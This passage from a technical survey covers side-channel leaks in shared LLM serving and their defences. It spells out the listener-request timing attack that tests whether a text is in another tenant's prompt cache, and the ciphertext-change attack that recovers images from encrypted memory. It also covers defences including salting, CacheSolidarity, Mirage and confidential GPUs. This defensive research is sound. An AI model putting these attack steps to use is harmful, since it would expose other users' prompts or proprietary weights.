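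Isolating each account's cache prevents reuse between accounts, and estimates of how much reuse is lost differ. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be small because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Addagada adds that most reuse comes from conversations, where each turn repeats the ones before it, and isolation does not prevent this. However, Pennas and colleagues cite measurements in which up to 30% of requests shared a prefix with another user's. When Yan and Zhang tested many tenants with a common prefix, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. A provider whose customers all use the same long instructions would therefore lose much more from isolation than one that serves private chats.

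Addagada's system, KVGov, uses isolation. It computes each customer's salt σ from the customer's identity and a secret kept on the server, and changes the first hash to

h₀ = H(σ, tokens of block 0).

Because each hash feeds into the next, this one change separates every block. The calculation takes 1.6 microseconds. Addagada reports that the change cuts the success rate of three attacks from 100% to 0% in a simulation, but the paper acknowledges that both results follow from the design. The argument that different salts cannot produce matching labels is better evidence than the simulation.

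KVGov also proposes recovering some of the lost reuse by leaving a common template unsalted and adding the salt where customers' prompts begin to differ. With a shared template of 2,000 tokens and 119 private tokens, the engine would process 8 blocks instead of 133. Addagada estimates a wait of 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep 92.8% of the time saved by full sharing, but has not measured this on a working server. The template would remain open to membership queries, which may not matter for public instructions but does if the template is confidential or shows which customer is using the service.

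### Restricting reuse after the first match

CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, lets different users share a cached prefix but limits how much of it they can reuse. The system stores two things with each block: the identity of the user who created it and a flag. Suppose Alice and Bob send the same instructions followed by different names. Bob's request reuses Alice's blocks for the instructions, and the system sets the flag on the last block the two requests share. If Carol then sends the instructions followed by a guess at Alice's name, she can reuse blocks only as far as the flagged one. The engine processes the rest of her prompt from scratch, even if her guess is right.

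This increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30% compared with separate caches. Average performance across several workloads stayed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing.

Pennas and colleagues prove a limited form of noninterference with two exceptions. The system does not protect a secret in the first block, and it does not stop an attacker whose first guess is right if no other user has yet triggered the flag. In their tests, it protected 96.12% of prompts that contained private details, while a correct first guess exposed an average of 3.24%. The guesses came from BERT, a small and fairly old language model, so an attacker with a better model would probably succeed more often. Pennas and colleagues say that only full isolation is enough for a service that needs absolute security.

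To save further time, CacheSolidarity can switch off its protection when cache hits and misses take such similar times that an attacker could not tell them apart, for instance under heavy load. This is safe only if the attacker can measure only the response to their own guess.

### Delaying the answers

Yan and Zhang's Mirage system shares the whole cache and delays answers when it detects a series of guesses. If a secret has H bits of uncertainty and an attacker learns at most C bits from each timing, the attacker needs at least about H/C probes to recover the secret reliably. The probes all start with the same known text and continue differently. Ordinary users seldom send such requests in quick succession.

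Mirage therefore counts the different continuations of each sensitive prefix. With the default settings, it serves the first continuation normally, and a second soon afterwards triggers delays. Mirage then holds back the whole answer so that its first token arrives no earlier than it would after a slow cache miss, at about the 97th percentile. It also shuffles the order of simultaneous answers, which defeats attacks like PromptPeek. The count falls over time, and the delays stop after about 138 seconds without new guesses.

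In Yan and Zhang's tests, this defence reduced the success of three attacks to 0.4% or less. The wait for a cached sensitive prompt was 150 milliseconds for an ordinary first visitor, about the same as without a defence, and 418 milliseconds for a request made during an attack. A classifier trained to distinguish delayed hits from misses still had an advantage of about 0.06, so an attacker would need about 17 probes for each bit of the secret.

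A service using Mirage must identify which prefixes are sensitive and decide whose requests to count together. With a single count for all users, Mirage delayed 93% of honest requests in a test where many people shared one sensitive prefix. Separate counts for each user removed these delays in a simulation, but would give an attacker one undelayed probe per account. Yan and Zhang do not claim that Mirage protects against the first guess, so it defends against reconstruction but not against a single membership query.

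### Where the saved time goes

Sun and Xiao's attack shows that delaying the response to a cache hit does not hide the hit. The engine still skips work, so it starts the next request sooner, and an attacker who sent that request can detect the difference.

A serving engine has a token budget for each round of scheduling, or step. The budget was 2,048 tokens in vLLM on the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao used. The engine takes requests in order of arrival and never idles while any are waiting. If a cache hit removes 1,024 tokens of work, every request behind it moves forward by the full 1,024 tokens. On an otherwise idle server, each of 16 requests behind such a hit finished 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier.

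The attacker sends a *probe*, which contains the text they want to test, and several *listeners*, which contain random text. On an idle server, four requests are enough:

1. A long request that fills two steps, so that the others have time to join the queue.
2. The probe, which ends with a few random tokens.
3. A listener that exactly fills the rest of the probe's step if the probe hits.
4. A second listener that fills a whole step.

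For example, a probe may consist of a 16-token text followed by 48 random tokens, with a listener request of 2,000 tokens. If the text is in the cache, the engine processes only the probe's 48 random tokens, and the two requests exactly fill the step's limit of 2,048 tokens. If the text is not in the cache, the requests need 2,064 tokens, so the last 16 wait for the next step and the listener's answer comes a full step later. In the experiments, the listener's answer arrived about 153 milliseconds after the first request's answer when the probe hit the cache, and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it when the probe missed.

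The advantage was between 0.985 and 0.989 with one probe per text. In a similar test with a 16-token hit, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of only 0.07.

### Listening on a busy server

On a busy server, other customers' requests take up part of each step, so the listeners' absolute times no longer distinguish a cache hit from a miss. The attacker instead sends one group of listeners before the probe and another after it, with every listener limited to one token of output. Listeners that finish in the same step return their answers together, so the attacker can see where each step ended. The attacker uses the first group to work out how many of their own tokens fit into a step. A probe that misses the cache uses more of that space than one that hits, so the next step boundary comes after fewer listeners in the second group. A complete burst takes 20 requests for a text of 4,096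 tokens, 52 for 1,024 and 176 for 256.

Sun and Xiao tested this on a single vLLM server while replaying a record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud. At up to half the server's capacity, one probe detected texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. For a text of 1,024 tokens at a quarter and half of capacity, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of between −0.03 and 0.19. CacheSolidarity would probably switch off its protection under these conditions.

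An earlier version of the attack had no long request at the end of the burst, and its advantage for 256-token texts was as low as 0.50. Sun and Xiao corrected this and reran the experiment. They then repeated it with every setting fixed in advance, so they are unlikely to have tuned the attack to one set of data.

The attack works best if no other request enters the queue during the burst. If the attacker sends n requests at a rate r, this window lasts

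w = 22 ms + (n − 1)/r,

where 22 milliseconds is its estimated length if all the requests leave at once. For a text of 1,024 tokens, 51 of the 52 requests fall within the window. At 655 requests per second they take 50/655 seconds, or 76 milliseconds, so the window lasts about 98. If other requests arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance that none interrupts is e^(−λw). At half of capacity, λ was 2.27 per second, which gives e^(−0.22), or about 0.80.

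If every interruption spoiled the attacker's reading, the guaranteed advantage would be only 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. Most did not, because another request misleads the attacker only if its length falls within a certain range. Within that range, 24 of 44 interruptions caused a wrong answer, compared with 3 of 180 outside it.

A provider could limit such bursts by enforcing its rate limits every second. An attacker would then need an allowance of about 3,000 requests per minute to send 51 in one second, though they could get around this by spreading the requests over a few accounts.

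At up to half of capacity, Sun and Xiao's attacker wrongly reported a hit in 1 of 782 trials, and the true rate is probably below 0.61%. At 0.61%, a reported hit would be correct only 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 were in the cache, and 14% of the time if one in 1,000 were. The attack therefore suits someone with a short list of plausible texts better than someone searching blindly.

### What this does to the defences

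Making a cache hit look like a miss does not stop these attacks, even if the provider does it perfectly, because attackers can detect the GPU time that the hit saves. Gu and colleagues had suggested delaying responses to hits, and noted that the provider would still save GPU time. Sun and Xiao assumed a defence that made the response to the attacker's probe identical to that of a miss. Their attack still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang because it does not use that response.

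The random delays proposed so far are also far too small. In Addagada's simulation, noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut PromptPeek's success to below 1%, but a cache hit there took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. The listeners can detect a much larger shift of a whole step, about 156 milliseconds. The attacker can also average over many listeners, and with k of them on each side of the probe, independent noise in the comparison falls in proportion to 1/√k.

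Sun and Xiao added the same 20 milliseconds of noise to their recordings from the loaded server, but the advantage stayed at 0.987 or more at loads up to half of capacity when the attacker used the regular rhythm of the steps to sort the answers. The noise reduced the advantage to 0.67 in one test on an idle server, where a 256-token hit shifted the listeners by only 10 milliseconds. To reduce it to 0.1 in all their idle-server tests, they had to delay each response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the size of the shift. Few users would accept the longest of these delays, since the cache saves only a fraction of a second.

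| Defence | What a listener attack can still reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| KVGov, salt in the first block | Nothing about other accounts | Follows from the design |
| KVGov, salt after a shared template | Whether someone recently used the template | Sun and Xiao's argument |
| KVGov, 20 ms of noise | Whether a text is in the cache, with advantage of at least 0.987 up to half of capacity | Noise added to recorded runs |
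| CacheSolidarity | The first match by a stranger, with advantage 0.979 to 0.983, and the position of flags, with 0.973 to 0.981 | Tests of the published code after a one-line correction |
| Mirage | Probably whether a text is in the cache, even during the delays | Inferred from the design, not tested |

The flags in CacheSolidarity create a new leak. The position of a flag left by the victim's prompt determines how much of the attacker's next prompt the engine will reuse, which affects the timing. The entry for Mirage is an inference because neither paper discusses the other. Mirage delays the answer but deliberately lets the GPU run at full speed, so requests queued behind a cache hit should still move forward. Yan and Zhang tested attackers who studied the complete response to a probe, but not attackers who timed unrelated requests.

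### Why any visible benefit leaks

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on all defences that share a cache. Let ε be the largest advantage that any attacker within the service's rate limits can get from one probe. Suppose k other accounts have sent or stored a text, and measure a tenant's benefit on a scale with range R, such as average waiting time up to a timeout of R seconds. Then the tenant's expected gain from that text satisfies

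gain ≤ R · k · ε.

A tenant's gain from content that k other accounts wrote is at most of order k times the leakage ε, so the tenant gains nothing if ε is zero. With a timeout of 1 second, ten other accounts and a leakage of 0.01, sharing can shorten the average wait by at most 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds.

The proof replaces the text with random text in one account's requests at a time. If the service leaks at most ε, each replacement changes the probability of anything the tenant can observe by at most ε. After k replacements, no other account's requests contain the text, and the probability of anything the tenant can observe has changed by at most kε. This is equivalent to having no sharing, so sharing can benefit the tenant by at most kε.

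The theorem applies to any tenants who stay within the rate limits, whatever the provider knows about their identities. It assumes that the other accounts request answers of fixed length and do not adapt later requests to the content of earlier answers. Real users do adapt their requests, but the assumption serves to exclude leaks that no cache defence could stop. The model of the engine also assumes that how long a step takes does not depend on the content of the text, which excludes mixture-of-experts models.

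The bound is loose for very popular texts. For example, if 100 accounts have sent a text and ε is 0.01, then kε is 1 and the theorem no longer restricts the gain. A provider might try sharing a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. But Sun and Xiao describe how an attacker with enough accounts can get around this by sending the text until the provider starts sharing it. If the attacker knows when the victim is active, they can then detect the victim's own hit.

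### The price of leaking nothing

A shared cache can in principle leak nothing if the provider keeps the entire saving. In Sun and Xiao's construction, the server simulates its scheduler as if every cache match between accounts were a miss. The real engine skips the cached work, but waits for the simulation before it starts the next step or releases any answer. Tenants get the same service as they would with separate caches, while the provider saves energy because the GPU is sometimes idle.

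The proof covers one server with exact timers. It also requires that an answer does not depend on which other requests the GPU processed with it, which vLLM does not currently guarantee. The simulated steps must include a margin long enough to cover uncertainty about how long the skipped work would have taken. Under constant heavy load, the server must add this margin to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not it does. Sun and Xiao estimate that the added waiting would cancel out the 68 milliseconds saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how precisely the provider can predict the length of a step.

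Precise timing is difficult because a GPU runs faster after sitting idle. In a small experiment with fixed deadlines and a 2% margin, work that followed a skipped step met its deadline more often, and an attacker could still get an advantage of 0.55. A 5% margin hid the difference in one run, but in a repeat with a different calibration, some leakage remained even with a nominal 7% margin.

### How far the attack reaches

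The listener attack supports only membership queries, so the attacker must already have the candidate text. Sun and Xiao do not reconstruct unknown prompts. In their most realistic example, a victim asked questions of a system that looks up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and adds them to the prompt. The attacker, who knew when the victim was asking, had to identify which of four passages the system had put first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

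Services with several servers are harder to attack. If the provider sends each request to the server that already holds its prefix, the probe reaches that server too, and the attacker's advantage for 1,024-token texts was still 0.87 or 0.88 with two servers and between 0.60 and 0.71 with four. If the provider instead assigns requests to servers in turn, regardless of what they have cached, a single probe gave an advantage of 0.45 with two servers and at most 0.11 with four. Honest users then miss the cache just as often as the attacker, so the provider loses much of the benefit of caching.

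Larger step budgets and fuller memory also weaken the attack. On an H100 GPU with a budget of 8,192 tokens, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.98 at a quarter of capacity. At half of capacity, it fell to 0.85 for 4,096-token texts and 0.66 for 16,384-token texts. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it fell to about 0.45 at half of capacity, because the attacker's own requests often pushed the victim's text out of memory before the probe arrived. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, so the success rate against a large provider is unknown.

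They recommend a separate salt for every group of users who trust each other. If several groups use one account, the reseller or company that holds it would have to send a different isolation key for each group, which vLLM's salt option already allows. A provider that still wants to share text between groups could offer customers this as an explicit choice and tell them what it may reveal.

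## Protected regions: enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Partitions and separate prompt caches isolate tenants from each other, but an operator who controls the machine can still read everything on it. A *protected region* is memory and computation that the hardware shields from all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is the hardware mechanism that creates this region.

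A protected region offers three guarantees. Other software cannot read its memory or alter it unnoticed. The hardware can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which code the region is running. And the owner of a secret can check that statement before releasing a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this works for a model's weights:

1. The model owner stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate key server.
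2. The program in the protected region creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the server an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The server checks the attestation, encrypts the key to the weights with the public key, and sends back the result.
4. The program uses its private key to recover the key to the weights, then decrypts them inside the region.

An attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe, so the people relying on it also need to audit the source code and confirm that the running program matches that source. The key server is another weak point. If it belongs to the model owner's cloud account, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can change the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the protected region.

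None of the three guarantees hides timing, access patterns or the volume of traffic. A program in a protected region still takes longer to process a longer prompt, and usually still shares a cache with other tenants' programs. Ordinary isolation already stops one tenant from reading another's memory, so a protected region adds much more protection against the operator than against other tenants.

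### From enclaves to confidential GPUs

Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an *enclave*. Users need to trust only the enclave and the processor, but the operating system still schedules the enclave and manages its memory. Spielman and colleagues used this control to recover a small network's weights.

A *confidential virtual machine* protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so customers can run existing software inside without rewriting it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each machine's private memory with a different key, so the hypervisor cannot recognise identical pages and merge them. This rules out Flush+Reload on private memory between two such machines, but not Prime+Probe.

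This convenience requires trusting much more code. In *SoK* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs for protecting GPUs and other accelerators. They counted 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, compared with 35,000 in the Intel module that manages such machines.

Disks and network cards only store or carry data, so a confidential virtual machine can encrypt the data before handing it over. A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so it needs its own protected region. Graviton (2018), the earliest design in the review, proposed secure contexts on the GPU. The GPU's command processor, which receives work from the driver, would protect these contexts from the rest of the system. NVIDIA's hardware is closed, so Graviton's designers could only emulate the change. Wang and colleagues point out that Graviton checks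 individual commands but not their order, so a dishonest host could rearrange the steps of a model.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial confidential GPU. Most of its memory becomes a *compute protected region*, an idea that grew out of the company's protection for copyrighted video. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University examined the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A firewall stops the host from reading the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers scanned the register space from the host, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of those 1,042 fields do.

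### One request through a confidential GPU

The H100 cannot provide this protection alone. It works with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and a prompt passes through both:

1. At start-up, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and directions of travel.
2. The GPU signs a report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip. The report contains 64 records, including measurements of the firmware. A verifier in the virtual machine checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
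3. The user's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested program can read it.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt in its private memory and splits it into tokens. It encrypts the token numbers for the GPU and puts them in a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach.
5. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the compute protected region.
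6. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted numbers. Its hardware prevents the computing units from accessing memory outside the protected region.
7. The copy engine encrypts the result and puts it in a staging buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it, turns it into text and encrypts the text for the user.

NVIDIA's CUDA software, which handles the transfers in steps 4 to 7, is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues inferred much of how these steps work from the keys it requests and from NVIDIA's other software. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from a newer GPU to the CPU, they recorded 17,505 calls to a decryption function, which together handled slightly more than that amount.

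The text is unencrypted on the CPU in steps 4 and 7. If the software looks up tokens in a table during these steps, the lookups pass through the processor's caches as usual. An attacker who could share the victim's core might still try the cache attack by Weiss and colleagues, but would also need a replacement for the shared library code that triggers the attack's measurements.

### Attaching an ordinary accelerator

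Many accelerators have no built-in protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe *bridging*, in which the provider attaches such an accelerator to a protected region on the CPU. The CPU or hypervisor can allow only the protected program to use the accelerator, for example by reserving the processor cores that communicate with it. Alternatively, the provider can treat the whole virtual machine as the protected region, with the accelerator inside it. This is simpler, but users must trust the operating system and everything else running in the virtual machine.

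In either case, data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that bridging is not completely secure and may be open to some side-channel attacks. It also needs other protections, such as isolated memory on the accelerator and disabled debugging tools. Another tenant normally cannot read the CPU-accelerator link, so the lack of encryption is more useful to an operator or a physical intruder.

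An accelerator with native support could in principle remove the CPU from the trusted part of the system. If the accelerator alone held the decryption key, the CPU could pass along encrypted data without reading it. In NVIDIA's current design, the CPU must still be trusted because it prepares the data and controls the GPU.

### The cost on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured the overhead of protection on a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each comparison on the same machine and model, with and without protection.

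| Workload | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, with overlapping of steps turned off | 1 | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | 1 | 1.2% median, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
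| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 32,768-token prompts and 2,048-token answers | 8 | None measurable |

The large loss in the first row comes mainly from the serving software. SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step, but with protection on, the GPU has to wait for the encrypted copy to finish. At 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed most of the delay.

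Protection also adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work. In vLLM, one decoding step involves about 185 such submissions, which gives an expected delay of

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step.

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds. With eight requests in each batch, this cut throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. An engine can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of operations as a *CUDA graph* and submitting it at once. In a synthetic test, a graph reduced the slowdown per step from 141% to 4%.

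When several GPUs run one model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid put the bandwidth loss at 10% for collective operations, in which all the GPUs exchange data at once, but their measurements of 156 and 185 gigabytes per second for the most common operation imply almost 16%. These exchanges are largest during prefill, so a service that gives short answers has fewer decoding steps over which to spread the added time. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 and kept 94% of the throughput.

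The 1.5% and 3% figures are medians of five runs. Most of the other multi-GPU results come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. With 2,048-token answers, single runs on eight GPUs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%.

The study assumes the system is secure and measures only the overhead of protection. It leaves out the time needed for attestation and for starting a confidential virtual machine. It also leaves out services that run prefill and decoding on separate machines, where the overhead may be higher because protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. No configuration divided a GPU among tenants, so the results are of little use for estimating the overhead of protecting several customers on one chip.

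Other designs may slow inference much more. Wang and colleagues simulated language models on a neural network chip that encrypts its own memory. The chip and the CPU encrypted data in blocks of different sizes and had to keep exchanging information about them. This increased the time to the first token by 48% to 73% and decoding time by 40% to 45%.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in six kinds of communication between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They assumed an attacker who controls the host and can read or change the staging buffers.

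| Communication | What the attacker can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but queue positions and other details are readable. Changing them could repeat, reorder or skip commands. |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. |
| Reports of memory faults | A visible pointer shows when a fault occurs. |
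| Management of memory shared between CPU and GPU | Some queue information is exposed, although signatures should stop altered commands from running. |
| Commands to wipe GPU memory | The commands are readable, and the attacker can alter the signals that report completion. |
| CUDA operations, including transfers of prompts and weights | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

An attacker who doesn't know where the readable queue information is can find it by searching memory for the table that lists its addresses. The table starts with its own address, so the attacker can check each page until one starts with the page's own address.

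The researchers showed that a dishonest host can follow some of the GPU's activity and perhaps disrupt it, but they did not recover any prompts or weights. They reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining details and hiding timing differences.

A fellow tenant could not carry out these attacks as described, because the hypervisor does not let one virtual machine read another's staging buffers. To use the timing differences, a tenant would have to detect them indirectly through contention, which the researchers did not test. They gave the whole GPU to one virtual machine, as is typical, so the victim had no neighbours on the GPU, though it could still have them on the CPU.

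### Weak points in other designs

Wang and colleagues list a wider range of attacks, most of which require control of the host or physical access. However, a fellow tenant could run a malicious program on the accelerator at the same time as the victim's to try to read the victim's memory or monitor its execution. Access controls on the accelerator can prevent direct reading. The review compares three defences (access control, memory encryption and attestation), none of which is designed to hide a victim's effect on a neighbour's timing.

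Of the 44 accelerators used in the reviewed designs, 34 did not support attestation, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed a complete system on particular products. Without attestation, a dishonest operator could replace the accelerator with an emulated one and record everything sent to it. Another tenant could not do this, because tenants do not choose which device the victim's virtual machine uses.

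### Reading changes in encrypted memory

Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *CIPHERSTEAL* (2025), recovered users' images from networks running in protected regions on a CPU. They never decrypted the memory. They used the fact that several TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. For a 16-byte block m at physical address P, the stored ciphertext is

c = E(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P),

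where E is encryption with a fixed key, T(P) is a mask that depends only on the address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. If a program writes a new value to the block, the ciphertext changes. If it writes the old value again, the ciphertext stays the same.

An attacker who can see when ciphertext changes can learn about a network's input from the activation function ReLU. Suppose a program fills an output area with zeros and then writes ReLU's results there. If a neuron's sum is −3, ReLU turns it into zero, so the program writes zero over zero and the ciphertext does not change. If the sum is 2, the ciphertext changes. The attacker therefore learns whether each sum was positive, and a network writes many such results for one image.

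These clues do not determine the image exactly, so the attack has two stages. The attacker first sends their own images to the network and trains a second network to turn the pattern of changes into a blurred picture. They then use a generative model to search for a realistic image that would produce the same blur. The table gives results for users' images. Its last column shows how often the original was the closest match to the recovered image among 100 images of the same class. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

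| Images and software | How the researchers obtained the changes | Recovered image gets the same label | Original is the closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, compiled with Glow | Emulation of every write | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| Chest X-rays, compiled with Glow | Emulation of every write | 90.1% | 84.5% |
| Chest X-rays, PyTorch | Emulation of every write | 77.1% | 63.9% |
| Chest X-rays, Transformer compiled with Glow | Log of the last write to each page | 52.2% | 26.3% |

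The attacker had examples of every class of digit and of seven of the fourteen diseases in the X-rays. The strongest results rely on emulation because the tool for recording every write did not work with the firmware that the researchers needed. The last row, which uses an existing logging tool and a larger network, is better evidence of what an attacker could do in practice, and the attack still did much better than guessing there.

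A fellow tenant could not carry out this attack, because it requires reading the ciphertext in the victim's memory. Only someone who controls the host or has a physical connection to the memory can do that. The attack also targets networks that run on the CPU. On an H100, the activations stay in GPU memory behind the firewall, so the host cannot monitor their ciphertext.

The attack by Yuan and colleagues uses ciphertext that the host can read, so it works even when the network accesses the same addresses for every input. Data-oblivious code, which removes differences in access pattern, would not stop it. The hardware would have to change the ciphertext at every write or prevent the host from reading it.

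### Attacks on the memory bus

A physical intruder can connect probes to the wires between the processor and its memory. Encryption hides the data on those wires, but the intruder may still see addresses and repeated ciphertext. On the H100, the working data is unencrypted in GPU memory, which sits in the same package as the chip and is hard to probe without destroying it. Gu and colleagues place attacks that open the package outside the threat model. Wang and colleagues found that more than half of the designs they reviewed were exposed to physical attacks because they left some memory or link unencrypted. A tenant with only remote access cannot carry out any of these attacks.

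### Confidential services and their exclusions

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed confidential computing products from three large cloud providers: AWS Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential VMs and Confidential Space, and Microsoft Azure's Confidential VMs. Customers can use these products to build a confidential inference service. The same companies also sell ready-made access to models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure AI services, but using one of these does not by itself guarantee that the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a protected region.

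A customer needs to ask where prompts are decrypted. If the provider decrypts them on arrival and then forwards them to a protected region, the region can still keep the model's weights secret from the provider, but not the prompts.

Contracts and outside reviews provide some of the remaining assurance. AWS promises in its service terms to rule out administrator access, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the design.

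The documents differ in what they exclude. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, leaves out denial of service, since whoever controls the host can always switch the machine off. The whitepaper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the links between accelerators. These links matter for large models because the H100 leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted even in its multi-GPU mode, while the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested encrypts it.

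It is less clear whether confidential hardware protects against side channels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this protection among the hardware's features, but also list cache attacks as a risk that an inference service inherits from the hardware. They add that some inherited risks may fall outside the threat model, and advise operators to install security updates promptly. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and restricts a common method of timing GPU operations. Asad and Grunseid still measured times with another clock on the GPU, so these restrictions do not remove every timer that an attacker might use.

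## Splitting a model between a protected region and an ordinary GPU

Many machines have a protected region only on the CPU, which is slow at the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) reported in *Slalom* that an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave, which at the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. Designers have therefore tried keeping a small secret part of the computation in the enclave and sending the rest to an ordinary GPU. They assume that an attacker can read everything on the GPU.

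### Hiding the input with a mask

Slalom hides the user's input from the GPU. It relies on the fact that matrix multiplication is linear. For weights W, an input x and a list of random numbers r (the mask),

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

The enclave chooses a random vector r and computes Wr in advance, where W is a layer's weight matrix. When the input x arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU, which returns W(x + r). The enclave then subtracts Wr to get Wx.

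For example, a tiny layer might have weights W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and an input x = (4, 7). Both processors keep only the remainder after dividing each number by 101.

| Step | Processor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose r and compute Wr in advance | Enclave | r = (60, 98), Wr = (16, 51) |
| Add the mask to the input | Enclave | x + r = (64, 4) |
| Multiply by W | GPU | (31, 76) |
| Subtract Wr | Enclave | (15, 25), which is Wx |

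Keeping only remainders makes the mask secure. If every r is equally likely, so is every remainder of x + r, and the GPU receives no information about x. Slalom rounds weights and activations to whole numbers and uses 2²⁴ − 3 instead of 101, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percent. The enclave must never use a mask twice, because an observer could subtract one masked input from the other to get the difference between the original inputs.

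The enclave also checks the GPU's results, using a method that Freivalds published in 1977. It picks a secret list s and computes sW in advance. If the GPU's result y is correct, then s · y equals sW · x. With s = (5, 2) in the example, sW is (12, 11) and both sides equal 24. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. At Slalom's settings, a malicious GPU had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result past the enclave in a 50-layer network.

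Masking does not work for nonlinear steps. ReLU turns −3 into 0, but if the enclave adds a mask of 5, ReLU returns 2, and subtracting ReLU(5) gives −3 instead of 0. The GPU therefore has to return each layer's result to the enclave, which applies the activation function and adds a new mask. In the image model VGG-16, nonlinear steps took only about 1.5% of the computing time, but the enclave and the GPU exchanged more than 50 megabytes per image.

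With masking and checking, Slalom ran VGG-16 10.7 times as fast as the enclave alone, and a modified version of the smaller MobileNet 4.1 times as fast. These figures exclude the time to prepare masks. For each mask r, computing Wr takes the enclave as much work as computing Wx, so Slalom only moves the slow work to quiet periods. Slalom therefore suits a service whose requests come in bursts better than one that is always busy.

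Slalom also exposes the weights to the GPU. This is harmless if the model is public or belongs to the server's operator, but a company that wants to keep its model secret needs additional protection.

### Three ways to protect the weights

| What stays in the enclave | What the GPU receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layers or weights | The remaining weights, unchanged | Several designs from 2018 to 2023 |
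| The key to a transformation | Transformed weights | SOTER, ArrowCloak |
| A small private addition | A public model | TEESlice |

Designers who protect only part of a model disagree about which part needs protection. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found designs that protected the early layers, the middle layers, the late layers, the largest weights or the nonlinear layers.

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Soter*, designed a system for devices outside the model owner's control. The system, SOTER, multiplies an operation's weights by a secret number. If the number is 7, the weights (2, −1, 3) become (14, −7, 21). The GPU's result is then 7 times too large, and the enclave divides it by 7. By default, SOTER sends a random selection of about 80% of the suitable operations to the GPU. This cut the delay by up to 72.6% compared with running everything in the enclave. But the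 ratios between the weights stay the same, so anyone who reads the GPU's memory learns the weights except for one unknown scaling factor.

TEESlice separates the private parts of a model from the public parts before training on private data. Earlier designers trained a private model first and then decided which parts to hide, by which time the private training had affected weights throughout the model. Li and colleagues put an unmodified public model on the GPU, add small private slices that run in the enclave, and train the slices on the private data, so the GPU never holds a weight that came from private training. They then shrink the slices as far as they can without losing accuracy. They report the same protection as running the whole model in the enclave, with a tenth of the computation that other split designs need.

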